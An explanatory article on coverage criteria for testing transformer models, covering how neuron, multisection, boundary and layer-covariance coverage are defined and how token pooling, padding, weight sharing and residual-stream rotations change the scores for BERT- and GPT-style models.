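# Neuron, attention and layer coverage for testing transformer models

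## What is neuron coverage, and what is inside a transformer encoder?

Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network's internal activity a test suite (a set of test inputs) triggers. Software engineers devised it in 2017 for image classifiers, by analogy with code coverage for ordinary programs. Several groups have since tried it on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, GPT and almost all current language models. A suite with higher coverage is meant to leave fewer of the network's possible behaviours unexamined, but for most of the measure's history researchers have disputed whether it does.

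### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. For example, a function might add a delivery fee to orders under 50 euros and nothing to larger ones. A test suite of only small orders executes one side of the condition, so its branch coverage is 50%, and adding more small orders can't expose a mistake on the other side. Testers also measure coverage of statements or whole paths. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes two main uses of coverage. Testers use it to judge whether a suite is adequate, and test generators use it as feedback when choosing which inputs to keep and mutate.

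Code coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because a single image runs practically every line of the network's code and brings coverage near 100%, while the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana therefore proposed counting the neurons that a test suite activates. They assumed that each neuron detects some feature of the input independently of the others, so a neuron that stays inactive throughout a test suite resembles a branch that no test has entered.

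Neuron coverage only loosely resembles code coverage. Code in an unvisited branch never runs, whereas the network computes every neuron for every input, and only a threshold the tester chooses separates active neurons from inactive ones. *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a post on the blog of the verification company Foretellix, argued that developers who forgot to train a driving network on unprotected left turns could reach 100% coverage on a very buggy system. Pei and colleagues agreed completely, replying that full neuron coverage, like full code coverage, gives no guarantee about all possible bugs.

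### What the criteria count

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a comparative study of coverage on transformers, put all the criteria into one general form. A criterion divides the network into coverage units and gives each unit a score based on the test suite; coverage is the sum of the scores, in most cases divided by the number of units. For plain neuron coverage (NC) the unit is a single neuron, and it scores 1 if its activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one input. Write *N* for the set of neurons, *T* for the test suite and out(*n*, *x*) for the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*:

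$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{\,n\in N : \text{there is an } x\in T \text{ with } \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\,\}|}{|N|}$$

DeepXplore rescales each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them with the threshold. Ren and colleagues call the metric NC when the threshold is zero and NC+ when it is higher. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on unmodified images and found average neuron coverage of 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2 and 1.2% at 0.75.

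A neuron that has exceeded its threshold once contributes nothing further to NC, so Ma and colleagues added finer criteria in *DeepGauge* (2018). Three of them start with a run over the training data, which yields for each neuron the lowest and the highest activation that occurred there. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts this range into *k* equal bins and counts the bins that the test suite reaches:

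$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}\text{(bins of } n \text{ reached by } T)}{k\,|N|}$$

The two boundary criteria count what falls outside the range. Let *U* be the set of neurons that exceed their training maximum on at least one test input, and *L* the set of those that fall below their training minimum. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both ends, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper one:

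$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T)=\frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) needs neither a threshold nor a training range. For each input it takes the *k* most active neurons of every layer, and it reports the share of all neurons that appear in such a group at least once:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{l}\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)\right|}{|N|}$$

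The *k* here is a number of neurons and has nothing to do with the number of bins in KMNC.

A toy layer of three neurons makes the differences visible. Suppose that on the training data each neuron ranged from 0 to 0.8, and that four test inputs produce these activations:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| x2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| x3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
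| x4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and no rescaling, x1 covers A and x3 covers B, but C's activation never exceeds 0.3, so NC is 2/3. NC rises to 3/3 with a threshold of 0.2 and falls to 1/3 with a threshold of 0.8, when only A is covered.

With *k* = 4, KMNC divides each neuron's range into the bins 0–0.2, 0.2–0.4, 0.4–0.6 and 0.6–0.8. Neuron A reaches the lowest bin (0.1) and the highest (0.7), and its value of 0.9 lies outside the range, so it counts for no bin. Neuron B reaches three bins (0.1, 0.3 and 0.7), and neuron C reaches two. Together they reach 7 of the 12 bins, or 58%. The 0.9 counts towards the boundary criteria instead, so SNAC is 1/3 and NBC is 1/6. With *k* = 1, TKNC is 2/3, because A is the most active neuron on three inputs and B on the fourth.

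Input x4 does not raise any of these scores, because the other three inputs already reach every bin, threshold and rank that it reaches. It does change the score for the last criterion, NLC.

NLC comes from *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* (2021), by Yuan and colleagues, who presented it at a software engineering conference in 2023. They treat a whole layer as the coverage unit and look at how the activations of its neurons spread and vary together over the test suite. For a layer *l* with *m* neurons, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and every other entry holds the covariance of a pair. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the entries, divides by their number and sums over the layers:

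$$\mathrm{NLC}(T)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l\times m_l}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\Sigma_{l,ij}|$$

In the toy layer, the variances of A, B and C are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.0075, and the covariances are −0.07 for A with B, −0.005 for A with C and 0 for B with C. Each covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the absolute values of its entries sum to 0.3075, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of 0.034. Without x4, the same calculation gives 0.042, so the larger suite has the lower score.

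Adding tests can lower NLC, which cannot happen with code coverage, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC therefore fails as a coverage criterion. They give the example of a neuron with activations of +10 and −10, whose variance drops from 100 to 62.5 when two tests with activations of +5 and −5 are added. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the score only when a new input raises it and otherwise ignoring the input, a variant that Ren and colleagues call NLC+. This prevents the drop but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the score is 62.5 if the ±5 pair comes first, because both pairs are kept, and 100 if it comes second, because it is discarded. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower NLC by up to 10.42% on real networks. The score also has no maximum,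 so testers cannot express it as a percentage or use it to tell when to stop.

Ren and colleagues also include causality-aware coverage (CC) in their comparison. Its units are the connections between neurons in adjacent layers, and it counts a connection as covered when a statistical independence test detects it in the test suite's activations.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether a higher NC makes a better test suite and found little evidence that it does. They used networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs, or that steer a car from camera images. They took suites of 100 images, evenly spread over the classes, and altered them with two standard adversarial attacks, algorithms that search for small changes to an image that make the network err. They added a term to each attack's objective that penalises a layer for concentrating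 its activity in a few neurons. By varying the weight of that term, they obtained 2,095 suites with different levels of NC, and then they correlated NC with the share of images that made the network err. Across 64 configurations (eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds), the correlation was strong and positive in two, both on the same digit classifier, and negative in 33. NC was no better at predicting whether the altered images still looked natural (1 strong positive result in 64) or whether the predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes (3 in 64). One suite of digits shows that NC can rise without any gain in variety. Its NC was about 40% higher than that of the original images, but 45% of the predictions were now for the digit 8, the class whose original images activate the most neurons.

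These numbers are strongest as evidence against using NC as a target for generating tests, which is also what Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against; they report correlations and do not call NC useless. The added term uses up some of the small amount of change that the attack is allowed. The average success rate of the attacks was 65% with the term switched off and 35% at its highest weight, so this probably explains some of the negative correlation. The experiment is weaker evidence about test suites assembled for other reasons and then scored with NC. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already offered an explanation for the more favourable results of earlier work: the faults that high-coverage testing found more likely came from the adversarial search than from the coverage.

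Yuan and colleagues kept the idea of coverage but measured it over layers instead of single neurons. They argued that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion that scores them one at a time describes the network badly. Harel-Canada and colleagues had made a similar point against NC. As evidence, Yuan and colleagues compared an ordinary test set of 10,000 images with 1,000 images that carried adversarial perturbations but still received the same predictions. Of the criteria they tried, only NLC gave the ordinary set the higher score, and they concluded that the others react to unfamiliar inputs whether or not those inputs reveal a fault. Kim and colleagues reject this way of judging criteria. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug covers very little, and a broad suite in which nothing fails covers a lot, so a good coverage criterion need not rank fault-revealing suites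 first. That is a fair point, but if coverage only records how widely a suite ranges over the network's internal states, researchers still have to show that ranging widely finds faults. Guo and colleagues listed that link among the field's open challenges in 2025.

### One sentence through BERT-base

Much of the work on coverage has used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters in 12 layers. Suppose someone has trained BERT-base further to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and gives it the sentence "The film was not bad."

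A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Here it produces six, one for each word and one for the full stop. BERT adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, which makes eight. The model looks up each token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers, in a table. It adds a vector for the token's position and another for the text segment the token belongs to, normalizes the sum, and passes the resulting grid of 8 by 768 numbers to the first layer. Every layer takes in and outputs a grid of this shape.

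A layer has two parts, and the first is attention, the only place in the encoder where information moves from one token to another. BERT-base runs 12 attention heads side by side in each layer. A head multiplies each token's 768 numbers by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, the query, the key and the value. Stacked over the eight tokens, these form the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and the head computes

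$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *d*ₖ is the length of a key, here 64. The product of *Q* with the transpose of *K* is an 8-by-8 table with a score for every pair of tokens. The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns each row into positive numbers that sum to 1, and these are the attention weights. If "not" gives "bad" a weight of 0.6, then 60% of what the head outputs at "not" comes from the value vector of "bad". For this sentence one head produces 64 attention weights and the 144 heads of the model together produce 9,216. A sentence twice as long would yield four times as many.

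The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which again gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and multiplies them by another learned matrix. In the next step, called the residual addition, the model adds the result to the vector that went into the attention step, so attention updates the token's vector rather than replacing it. The running vector that each token carries through the network is called the residual stream.

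The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, handles each token separately and with the same weights. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of them, and contracts the result to 768:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sigma(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In BERT, σ is GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. Another residual addition follows the feed-forward network. The 3,072 intermediate values are the closest equivalent in a transformer to neurons as DeepXplore uses the term, and BERT-base has 36,864 of them over its 12 layers. Each produces one activation per token, so eight for this sentence, but all the criteria above except NLC require a single result per neuron and input. Token pooling reduces the eight activations to one number.

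Layer normalization is the remaining ingredient. It takes one token's vector *x*, subtracts the mean μ of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation *s*, and applies a learned gain γ and a learned shift β to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{s}+\beta$$

Its position differs between model families. BERT normalizes after each part of the layer, once it has made the residual addition. GPT-2 and most of the GPT-style models that followed it normalize the input to each part and leave the sum alone:

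$$\text{BERT: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}\big(x+F(x)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{GPT-2: } x \leftarrow x+F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

*F* stands for the attention or feed-forward part. BERT therefore normalizes every vector just before passing it to the next layer, while GPT-2 passes the residual stream between layers without normalizing it. This difference affects any criterion that compares activations with a fixed threshold or compares one layer with another.

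After the twelfth layer, the film classifier uses only the classification token's row of the grid. The 768 numbers in that row pass through one more small layer, and a final matrix turns the result into two scores, for "positive" and "negative". The other seven rows affect these scores only through the information that attention carried from them to the classification token in the twelve layers.

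BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder-only models. They read the whole text at once, and each token can use information from every other token, before or after it. GPT-2 and LLaMA are decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. A mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, so in an 8-by-8 table of attention weights, 28 of the 64 entries are zero for every input. A coverage criterion that counted those entries could never reach 100%. T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the input as BERT does, and its decoder generates the output under a mask. Each decoder layer also has an additional attention step that uses the encoder's output.

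## What counts as a neuron when every token passes through the same weights?

BERT-base runs the same feed-forward neurons on every token, so a 200-token film review produces 200 activations of each neuron. DeepXplore's formula takes only one activation per neuron for each input. Anyone who applies it to a transformer must decide how to handle the other activations and which values inside a layer count as neurons. Researchers have made these choices differently, so their coverage percentages are not comparable.

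### Which numbers count

Ren and colleagues count four groups of numbers in each layer as neurons. In BERT-base, these are the 768 concatenated outputs of the attention heads, the projection matrix's 768 outputs, the feed-forward network's 3,072 hidden values, and its 768 outputs. That gives 5,376 neurons per layer and 64,512 across the twelve layers. Ren and colleagues leave out queries, keys and values because these only serve to compute attention, although they suggest that future criteria should use them. The count also omits the attention weights.

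Only the hidden values are neurons in DeepXplore's sense. The projection is a linear function of the head outputs, and the feed-forward output is a linear function of the hidden values, so 1,536 of the 5,376 units counted in a layer are combinations of other counted units. Much of the same activity therefore enters the score twice, although these units are not entirely redundant, because a sum can pass a threshold that none of its parts passes.

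Two other groups leave out the feed-forward hidden values, of which BERT-base has 3,072 per layer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested four decoder-only models and counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. The same choice in BERT-base would give 2 × 768 × 12 = 18,432 units. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, tested BERT and RoBERTa. They counted the entries of every token's vector as it leaves a layer, and also counted all the attention weights.

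### One neuron under four rules

On the film review "Not bad.", a neuron in BERT might have an activation of 0.1 on "Not", 0.9 on "bad" and 0.2 on the full stop. This example uses a threshold of 0.5 and ignores the two special tokens that BERT adds to the review.

| Rule | Compared with 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 0.4 | not covered |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.9 | covered |
| Last token only | 0.2 | not covered |
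| Each position separately | 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 | one unit of three covered |

Every row uses the same network, input and threshold, but this one neuron's coverage is 0%, 100%, 0% or 33%.

### The mean, and the comparison with images

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all input tokens. They think this reduces noise, gives one stable value for the whole text, keeps computation low and works for every kind of transformer.

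The mean can bury a response to a single word. If a neuron has activation *a* on one token and a lower activation *b* on the other *n* − 1, its mean is

$$\bar{a}=b+\frac{a-b}{n}$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the mean over 20 tokens is 0.14. Twenty tokens is about the average length in SNLI, one of the datasets Ren and colleagues used, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The mean passes 0.5 only if more than half of the tokens trigger the neuron. That might happen for a neuron that follows the topic of a whole text, but it will not happen for one that reacts to negation, even though a single "not" can reverse the verdict of a film review.

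Neuron coverage can be high even when each neuron's activation is averaged over a text. With 5,000 correctly classified inputs, Ren and colleagues measured 99.9% neuron coverage on BERT at a threshold of 0.5, which means nearly every neuron's average was high enough on at least one text. Because the score uses averages, it doesn't show whether any neuron ever reacted sharply to a single word.

The problem is milder for KMNC, NBC and SNAC, which compare activations with their range in the training data. If testers also average over tokens in the training data, the range shrinks along with the values. Text length still matters because averages over fewer tokens vary more. If the tokens in a text were independent, averages over 5 tokens would have twice the standard deviation of averages over 20. Averages for very short texts could then fall outside a range set mostly by longer texts, which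 would raise boundary coverage even if the short texts contained nothing unusual. Tokens in real text are not independent, so testers would have to measure the size of this effect.

NLC also loses information when a neuron's activations are first averaged over each text. Across texts of equal length, the neuron's variance over all tokens is the variance between the texts' averages plus the average variance within a text, and averaging first discards the second term. The three activations for "Not bad." have a variance of 0.127, which is lost when their average, 0.4, replaces them. NLC could in principle keep the variance within texts by treating every token as a separate sample.

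Taking the mean over tokens has a precedent in convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes one activation at each location. Each kernel's activations form a channel. Ren and colleagues report that coverage tools for these networks commonly pool each channel over its locations, and they treat the tokens of a text the same way.

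The analogy holds for the weights, since in both cases one set of weights produces many activations, and it seems odd to call each activation a different neuron. But image classifiers usually resize their inputs to fixed dimensions, so every image yields the same number of activations per channel and the length effects above hardly arise. Many convolutional classifiers, including ResNet, also average each channel over the image before the final decision, so a tester who averages the last channels measures a quantity that the network uses. The film classifier built on BERT instead uses only the classification token's row in its last step. In a mean over all tokens, that row has a weight of 1/8 for an eight-token input and 1/128 for a 128-token input.

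### The maximum and the length of the text

Taking the maximum preserves the reaction to "bad", at the price of favouring long inputs. Suppose a neuron passes the threshold on any given token with probability *p*, independently of the other tokens. The chance that a text of *n* tokens covers it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.02, a text of 20 tokens has a 33% chance of covering the neuron, and a text of 200 tokens has a 98% chance. Ten texts of 20 tokens each also have a 98% chance between them. Under this rule, the effective size of a test suite is its number of tokens, so comparing two suites with the same number of texts is unfair if one has longer texts.

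Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, a set of coverage criteria for models that generate text, apply such a rule to the tokens of the model's answer. Their instant hyperactive neuron coverage counts a neuron if its activation exceeds a threshold *h* at any step of the generation, which is the same as comparing the maximum with *h*. A stricter version, frequent hyperactive neuron coverage, requires more than *r* such steps within one answer. Write φₙ(*x*, *t*) for the activation of neuron *n* at step *t* of the answer to prompt *x*. The two conditions are

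$$\max_t \varphi_n(x,t)>h \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\{\,t:\varphi_n(x,t)>h\,\}\big|>r$$

The second condition filters out neurons that fire once by chance, and it is the same as the first when *r* = 0. Longer answers still have an advantage, because *r* is a number of steps, not a share of them. An answer with *r* tokens or fewer cannot cover any neuron. A tester could instead require a proportion of the tokens, which would stop answers from gaining just by being long but would have the same weakness with single words as the mean.

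### Only the last token

Zhou and colleagues take one activation per neuron, at the last token of the user's query. Their models are decoder-only, so this is the only query token that can carry information about the whole query. They also examine the states after each newly generated token to find which token best reveals abnormal behaviour.

This rule gives queries of any length the same number of activations. It measures the model's state as it begins its answer, which differs from the activity that led there. In the example, the neuron with an activation of 0.9 on "bad" has only 0.2 on the full stop. Attention can carry information about "bad" to the full stop, but that information may show up in other neurons. For a 20-token query, a tester who uses only the last token ignores 95% of the feed-forward activations.

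The argument for using the last token does not apply to BERT, where every token has access to the whole text and the last token is a separator with no special role. The closest equivalent is the classification token. Using it is well justified in the final layer, because the film classifier uses nothing else from that layer, but less so in earlier layers, where the other rows still feed into the classification token through attention.

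### A separate neuron at each position

Sekhon and colleagues avoid pooling by treating each position separately. They count the 300th entry of the vector at position 5 and the 300th entry at position 6 as two units. Each has its own range of values from the training data, which they divide into bins as in KMNC. Every attention weight is also a unit, identified by its layer, its head and the two positions it connects. Their final criterion, MNCOVER, adds learned masks that restrict the count to important words and word pairs.

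For BERT-base with a maximum of 128 tokens, they give the number of vector entries as 128 × 768 × 13 and print the result as about 0.1 million, but the product is 1,277,952. A single layer has 98,304 entries, so they probably left out the factor of 13 in the calculation. That factor presumably stands for the twelve layers plus the initial embeddings. There are 128 × 128 × 12 × 12 = 2,359,296 attention weights, which they round to 2 million. The total is about 3.6 million units, 56 times as many as under the pooled scheme of Ren and colleagues.

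Most of these units belong to positions that a short text does not have. If no text in a suite exceeds 20 tokens, and the tester ignores padding, the limits are as follows:

| Kind of unit | In total | Within 20 positions | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector entries | 1,277,952 | 199,680 | 1,078,272 (84.4%) |
| Attention weights | 2,359,296 | 57,600 | 2,301,696 (97.6%) |

The problem is worse for attention weights because their number grows with the square of the length. If both kinds of unit have equal weight in the score, coverage of this suite cannot exceed 7.1%, no matter how many texts the tester adds or how varied they are. To address this, the tester could count only positions that occur in the data, or report the highest coverage that texts of the given lengths could reach.

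This ceiling makes one published result harder to interpret. Sekhon and colleagues obtained MNCOVER scores between 0.175 and 0.185 on three test sets for a 24-layer RoBERTa model. They attributed the low scores to the model's large architecture, which 1,000 samples per set may have been too few to explore. Empty positions could also lower the scores, as could the masks, which remove units from the score's numerator but not its denominator. A tester cannot determine from a score of 0.18 alone which of these keeps it low.

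Counting each position separately also makes coverage sensitive to shifts. In "Not bad." the example neuron passes the threshold at position 2. In "Well, not bad." the word "bad" is at position 4 if the comma counts as a token, so the same reaction from the same weights covers a new unit. The gain is sometimes real, because BERT adds a position vector to each token and a different position can change what the model does. But a tester could raise coverage considerably by putting filler in front of old tests. The problem is smaller for tests generated from templates, such as those Sekhon and colleagues used. "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked this aircraft" have "I liked" at the same positions, so their overlap remains visible.

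Another weakness of late positions is that they have less data. Only training texts of at least 100 tokens supply values for position 100, so in a dataset of short sentences the bins at that position are based on few observations or none.

Some criteria would need too much storage if a neuron were counted separately at each token position. NLC needs a covariance matrix for each layer, and for 3,072 pooled neurons that matrix has 9.4 million entries. Counting each neuron separately at 128 positions would raise that to about 155 billion. Even without such matrices, Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 queries. They dropped KMNC, NBC and SNAC from their study because finding each neuron's range on all the training data would have taken too long.

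### Padding and truncation

Programs usually run BERT on several texts at once. Every text in a batch must have the same number of tokens, so the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. A mask sets the attention weights on padding tokens to zero, which keeps them from influencing the real tokens. However, the model still computes a vector at each padding position and sends it through the feed-forward network, producing activations that exist only because of the batching.

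Including padding tokens can change every result in the example. If the neuron's activation on padding is 0, padding "Not bad." from three tokens to eight lowers the mean from 0.4 to 0.15. If the activation on padding is 0.6, the mean rises to 0.525 and the neuron counts as covered. The maximum would then exceed the threshold on padding alone, even if "bad" had no effect. When padding follows the text, a program that takes the last token has to find the last real one. If the tester counts each position separately, padding fills the positions that short texts leave empty, which raises coverage of later positions even though no words appear there. Many programs pad only to the longest text in the batch, so the same sentence can get a different score depending on the other texts in the batch.

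The correction for the mean is simple. With *m*ᵢ = 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding, the tester computes

$$\bar{a}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,a_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Ren and colleagues average over all input tokens but do not state whether these include padding. The texts have an average length of about 20 and a maximum of 128, so padding could make up most of the tokens in their average if they padded every text to the maximum.

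Truncation has the opposite effect on long texts because it removes everything beyond the maximum length. Ren and colleagues cut inputs at 128 tokens in most datasets and at 256 in the one with the longest texts. Their paper describes that dataset as film reviews in one passage and as news items in another. Its texts average 233 words, and tokenizers split some words into several pieces, so many of the texts probably lose their ending. In preliminary tests the cut changed accuracy by less than 2%, but we cannot tell from accuracy which neurons the missing passages would have covered.

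### When layers share their weights too

ALBERT, one of the models in the study by Ren and colleagues, is a compact variant of BERT that applies one layer's weights twelve times in succession. It has 12 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, largely because of this reuse. Each feed-forward neuron in ALBERT therefore runs on every token in each of twelve passes, so testers can count it as one neuron or as twelve.

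With the four groups of numbers that Ren and colleagues use, the base version of ALBERT has 5,376 neurons under the first option and 64,512 under the second. If a neuron exceeds its threshold in only one of the twelve passes, its coverage is 100% when the tester counts it once and 8% when the tester counts it twelve times. Ren and colleagues list ALBERT with 12 layers but do not explain which count they use. A tester could even make the choice by accident. If the program stores activations under the name of the weights that produced them, each pass overwrites the previous one and only the activations from the twelfth remain.

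The argument for pooling tokens was that they share weights, which would also require pooling ALBERT's twelve passes. If a neuron is instead a place in the computation, each shared unit in ALBERT counts as twelve neurons, and every token position also has its own neurons, more than 8 million of them for 128 tokens. A tester can defend separating passes while pooling tokens, since early and late passes receive systematically different inputs and the tester may want to know that the late ones saw little variety. But similar reasoning supports separating the classification token from ordinary words, so the tester needs a reason beyond shared weights to pool tokens and not passes.

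### Comparisons between the rules

None of these four studies applies the mean, the maximum, the last token and separate positions to the same model and test suites. The closest comparison is in LeCov, where Xie and colleagues report both of their rules side by side. They mutated 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models give truthful answers, into suites of 1,000. The original questions came from one, two, three or all of the dataset's categories, so the later suites covered more subjects.

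| Model | Any step: one category → all | More than *r* steps: one category → all |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 90.8% → 99.6% | 70.1% → 77.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 83.2% → 96.7% | 73.7% → 84.3% |
| Vicuna | 86.9% → 96.7% | 67.9% → 86.4% |

At the same threshold, the stricter rule can never give the higher score, so the increases are more informative than the gap between the columns. On Vicuna, the wider range of subjects adds 18 percentage points under the stricter rule and 10 under the looser one. On the two LLaMA models, the looser rule shows the larger increase, but on the smaller model it leaves only 0.4% of the neurons uncovered, so further tests can barely raise the score. Three models and one dataset are too few to prefer either rule, and both rules are of the same kind, since they count the steps above a threshold.

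Ren and colleagues leave the choice of tokens to future work and point out that the number of possible subsets of tokens and layers grows exponentially. Comparing only the four basic rules would take far less computation, because running the model once on each text gives the activations for all four.

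## How do residual connections and layer normalization affect neuron coverage?

A pooling rule produces one number per neuron and text, but the meaning of that number depends on the neuron's position in the layer. A feed-forward hidden neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Most other units in coverage counts are coordinates of vectors, and because of how residual connections and normalization work, it is possible to change those coordinates drastically without changing any prediction.

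Residual connections also make the counts for different layers overlap. Suppose one coordinate of a token's vector is 0.9 after the embeddings, and each of the twelve layers of a GPT-2-style model changes it by at most 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the coordinate counts as covered after all twelve layers, although none of them changed it much. Sekhon and colleagues measure coverage on the vectors after the residual addition, so their counts can overlap in this way, though BERT's normalization after each addition weakens the effect. Ren and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues avoid the overlap by measuring coverage on what each part of a layer adds.

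### The same model in rotated coordinates

In an example residual stream with only two coordinates, test suite A has two texts that produce the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and test suite B has two that produce (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7). A 45-degree rotation moves A's vectors to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), and B's to (0, 0.99) and (0, −0.99).

| Suite and axes | NC, threshold 0.8 | Sum of absolute covariances | Frobenius norm |
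|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A, rotated | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| B, original | 0% | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| B, rotated | 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

NC ranks A above B on the original axes, but rotating the axes reverses this ranking. It also reverses the ranking by the sum of absolute covariances, which NLC is based on. Only the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, stays the same, because rotations always preserve it. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses this standard result to compress models.

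The sum can change far more in a wide layer. If all the variance of *m* coordinates lies along one axis, the covariance matrix has a single nonzero entry *v*. A rotation that spreads it evenly over all the axes gives *m*² entries of size *v*/*m*, so the sum rises from *v* to *mv*, a 768-fold increase for BERT-base's 768 coordinates.

This would not matter if the rotated network were a different model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that it can be the same one. They wanted to shrink models by finding coordinates that carry so little that deleting them does little harm. Let *Q* be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or mirrors vectors and keeps their lengths. Every matrix that adds to the residual stream gets a factor *Q*, and every matrix that takes its input from the stream gets a factor *Q*ᵀ, which undoes the rotation:

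$$\tilde W_{\mathrm{out}}=W_{\mathrm{out}}\,Q\qquad \tilde W_{\mathrm{in}}=Q^{\top}W_{\mathrm{in}}\qquad (xQ)(Q^{\top}W_{\mathrm{in}})=xW_{\mathrm{in}}$$

The embeddings and output biases rotate too, and the final matrix reverses the rotation. Residual additions still work because *xQ* + *FQ* = (*x* + *F*)*Q*. The normalization has to be RMSNorm, a simpler relative of layer normalization that divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before or after normalizing gives the same result. *DOTResize* (2025) points out that this doesn't hold for an arbitrary invertible matrix, because stretching one axis changes the length.

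GPT-2 uses full layer normalization, which subtracts the mean and so singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason an arbitrary rotation fails there. Ashkboos and colleagues solve the problem by subtracting the mean in advance, in the embeddings and in the matrices that add to the residual stream, and by multiplying the gain into the matrix after the normalization. This leaves RMSNorm without a gain, so the theorem applies.

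Researchers use such rotated models. *TopK-Guided* (2026), a method that saves computation by skipping small activations, uses rotated weights in all its experiments. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove extreme activations before storing numbers in four bits. A tester who measured NC on a model's residual coordinates before and after the rotation would get different scores for identical behaviour.

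### Does the argument hold for BERT?

In GPT-2, the normalized vector goes only into the next attention or feed-forward part, so that part's input matrix can absorb the layer normalization gain. This does not fully work in BERT, which also adds the normalized vector to that part's output through a residual connection that has no matrix to absorb the gain.

Suppose the normalized vector is (1, 0) and the two gains are 2 and 1. Applying the gains gives (2, 0), which has length 2. If the normalized vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the same gains give (1.41, 0.71), which has length 1.58. Rotations preserve length, so no later rotation can undo the difference. BERT's residual coordinates could be rotated freely only if all the gains within each normalization were equal and the rotation left the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

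This follows from BERT's equations, but Ashkboos and colleagues applied their method only to decoder-only models. It also doesn't show that each coordinate of BERT means something, because an engineer could replace the gains with a full matrix on the residual route and get the same predictions for every text in rotated coordinates. The modified model would no longer have BERT's standard architecture. Ashkboos and colleagues also add matrices on that route, because they use a different rotation for each layer.

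### What training does to the axes

Some residual axes in a GPT-style model reach unusually large values after training, although nothing in the architecture makes one axis more important than another. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. If the model represented features of the text in random directions, each feature would spread over all the coordinates and contribute about 1/√1280 of its size to each, so even a feature of size 60 would add only about 1.7.

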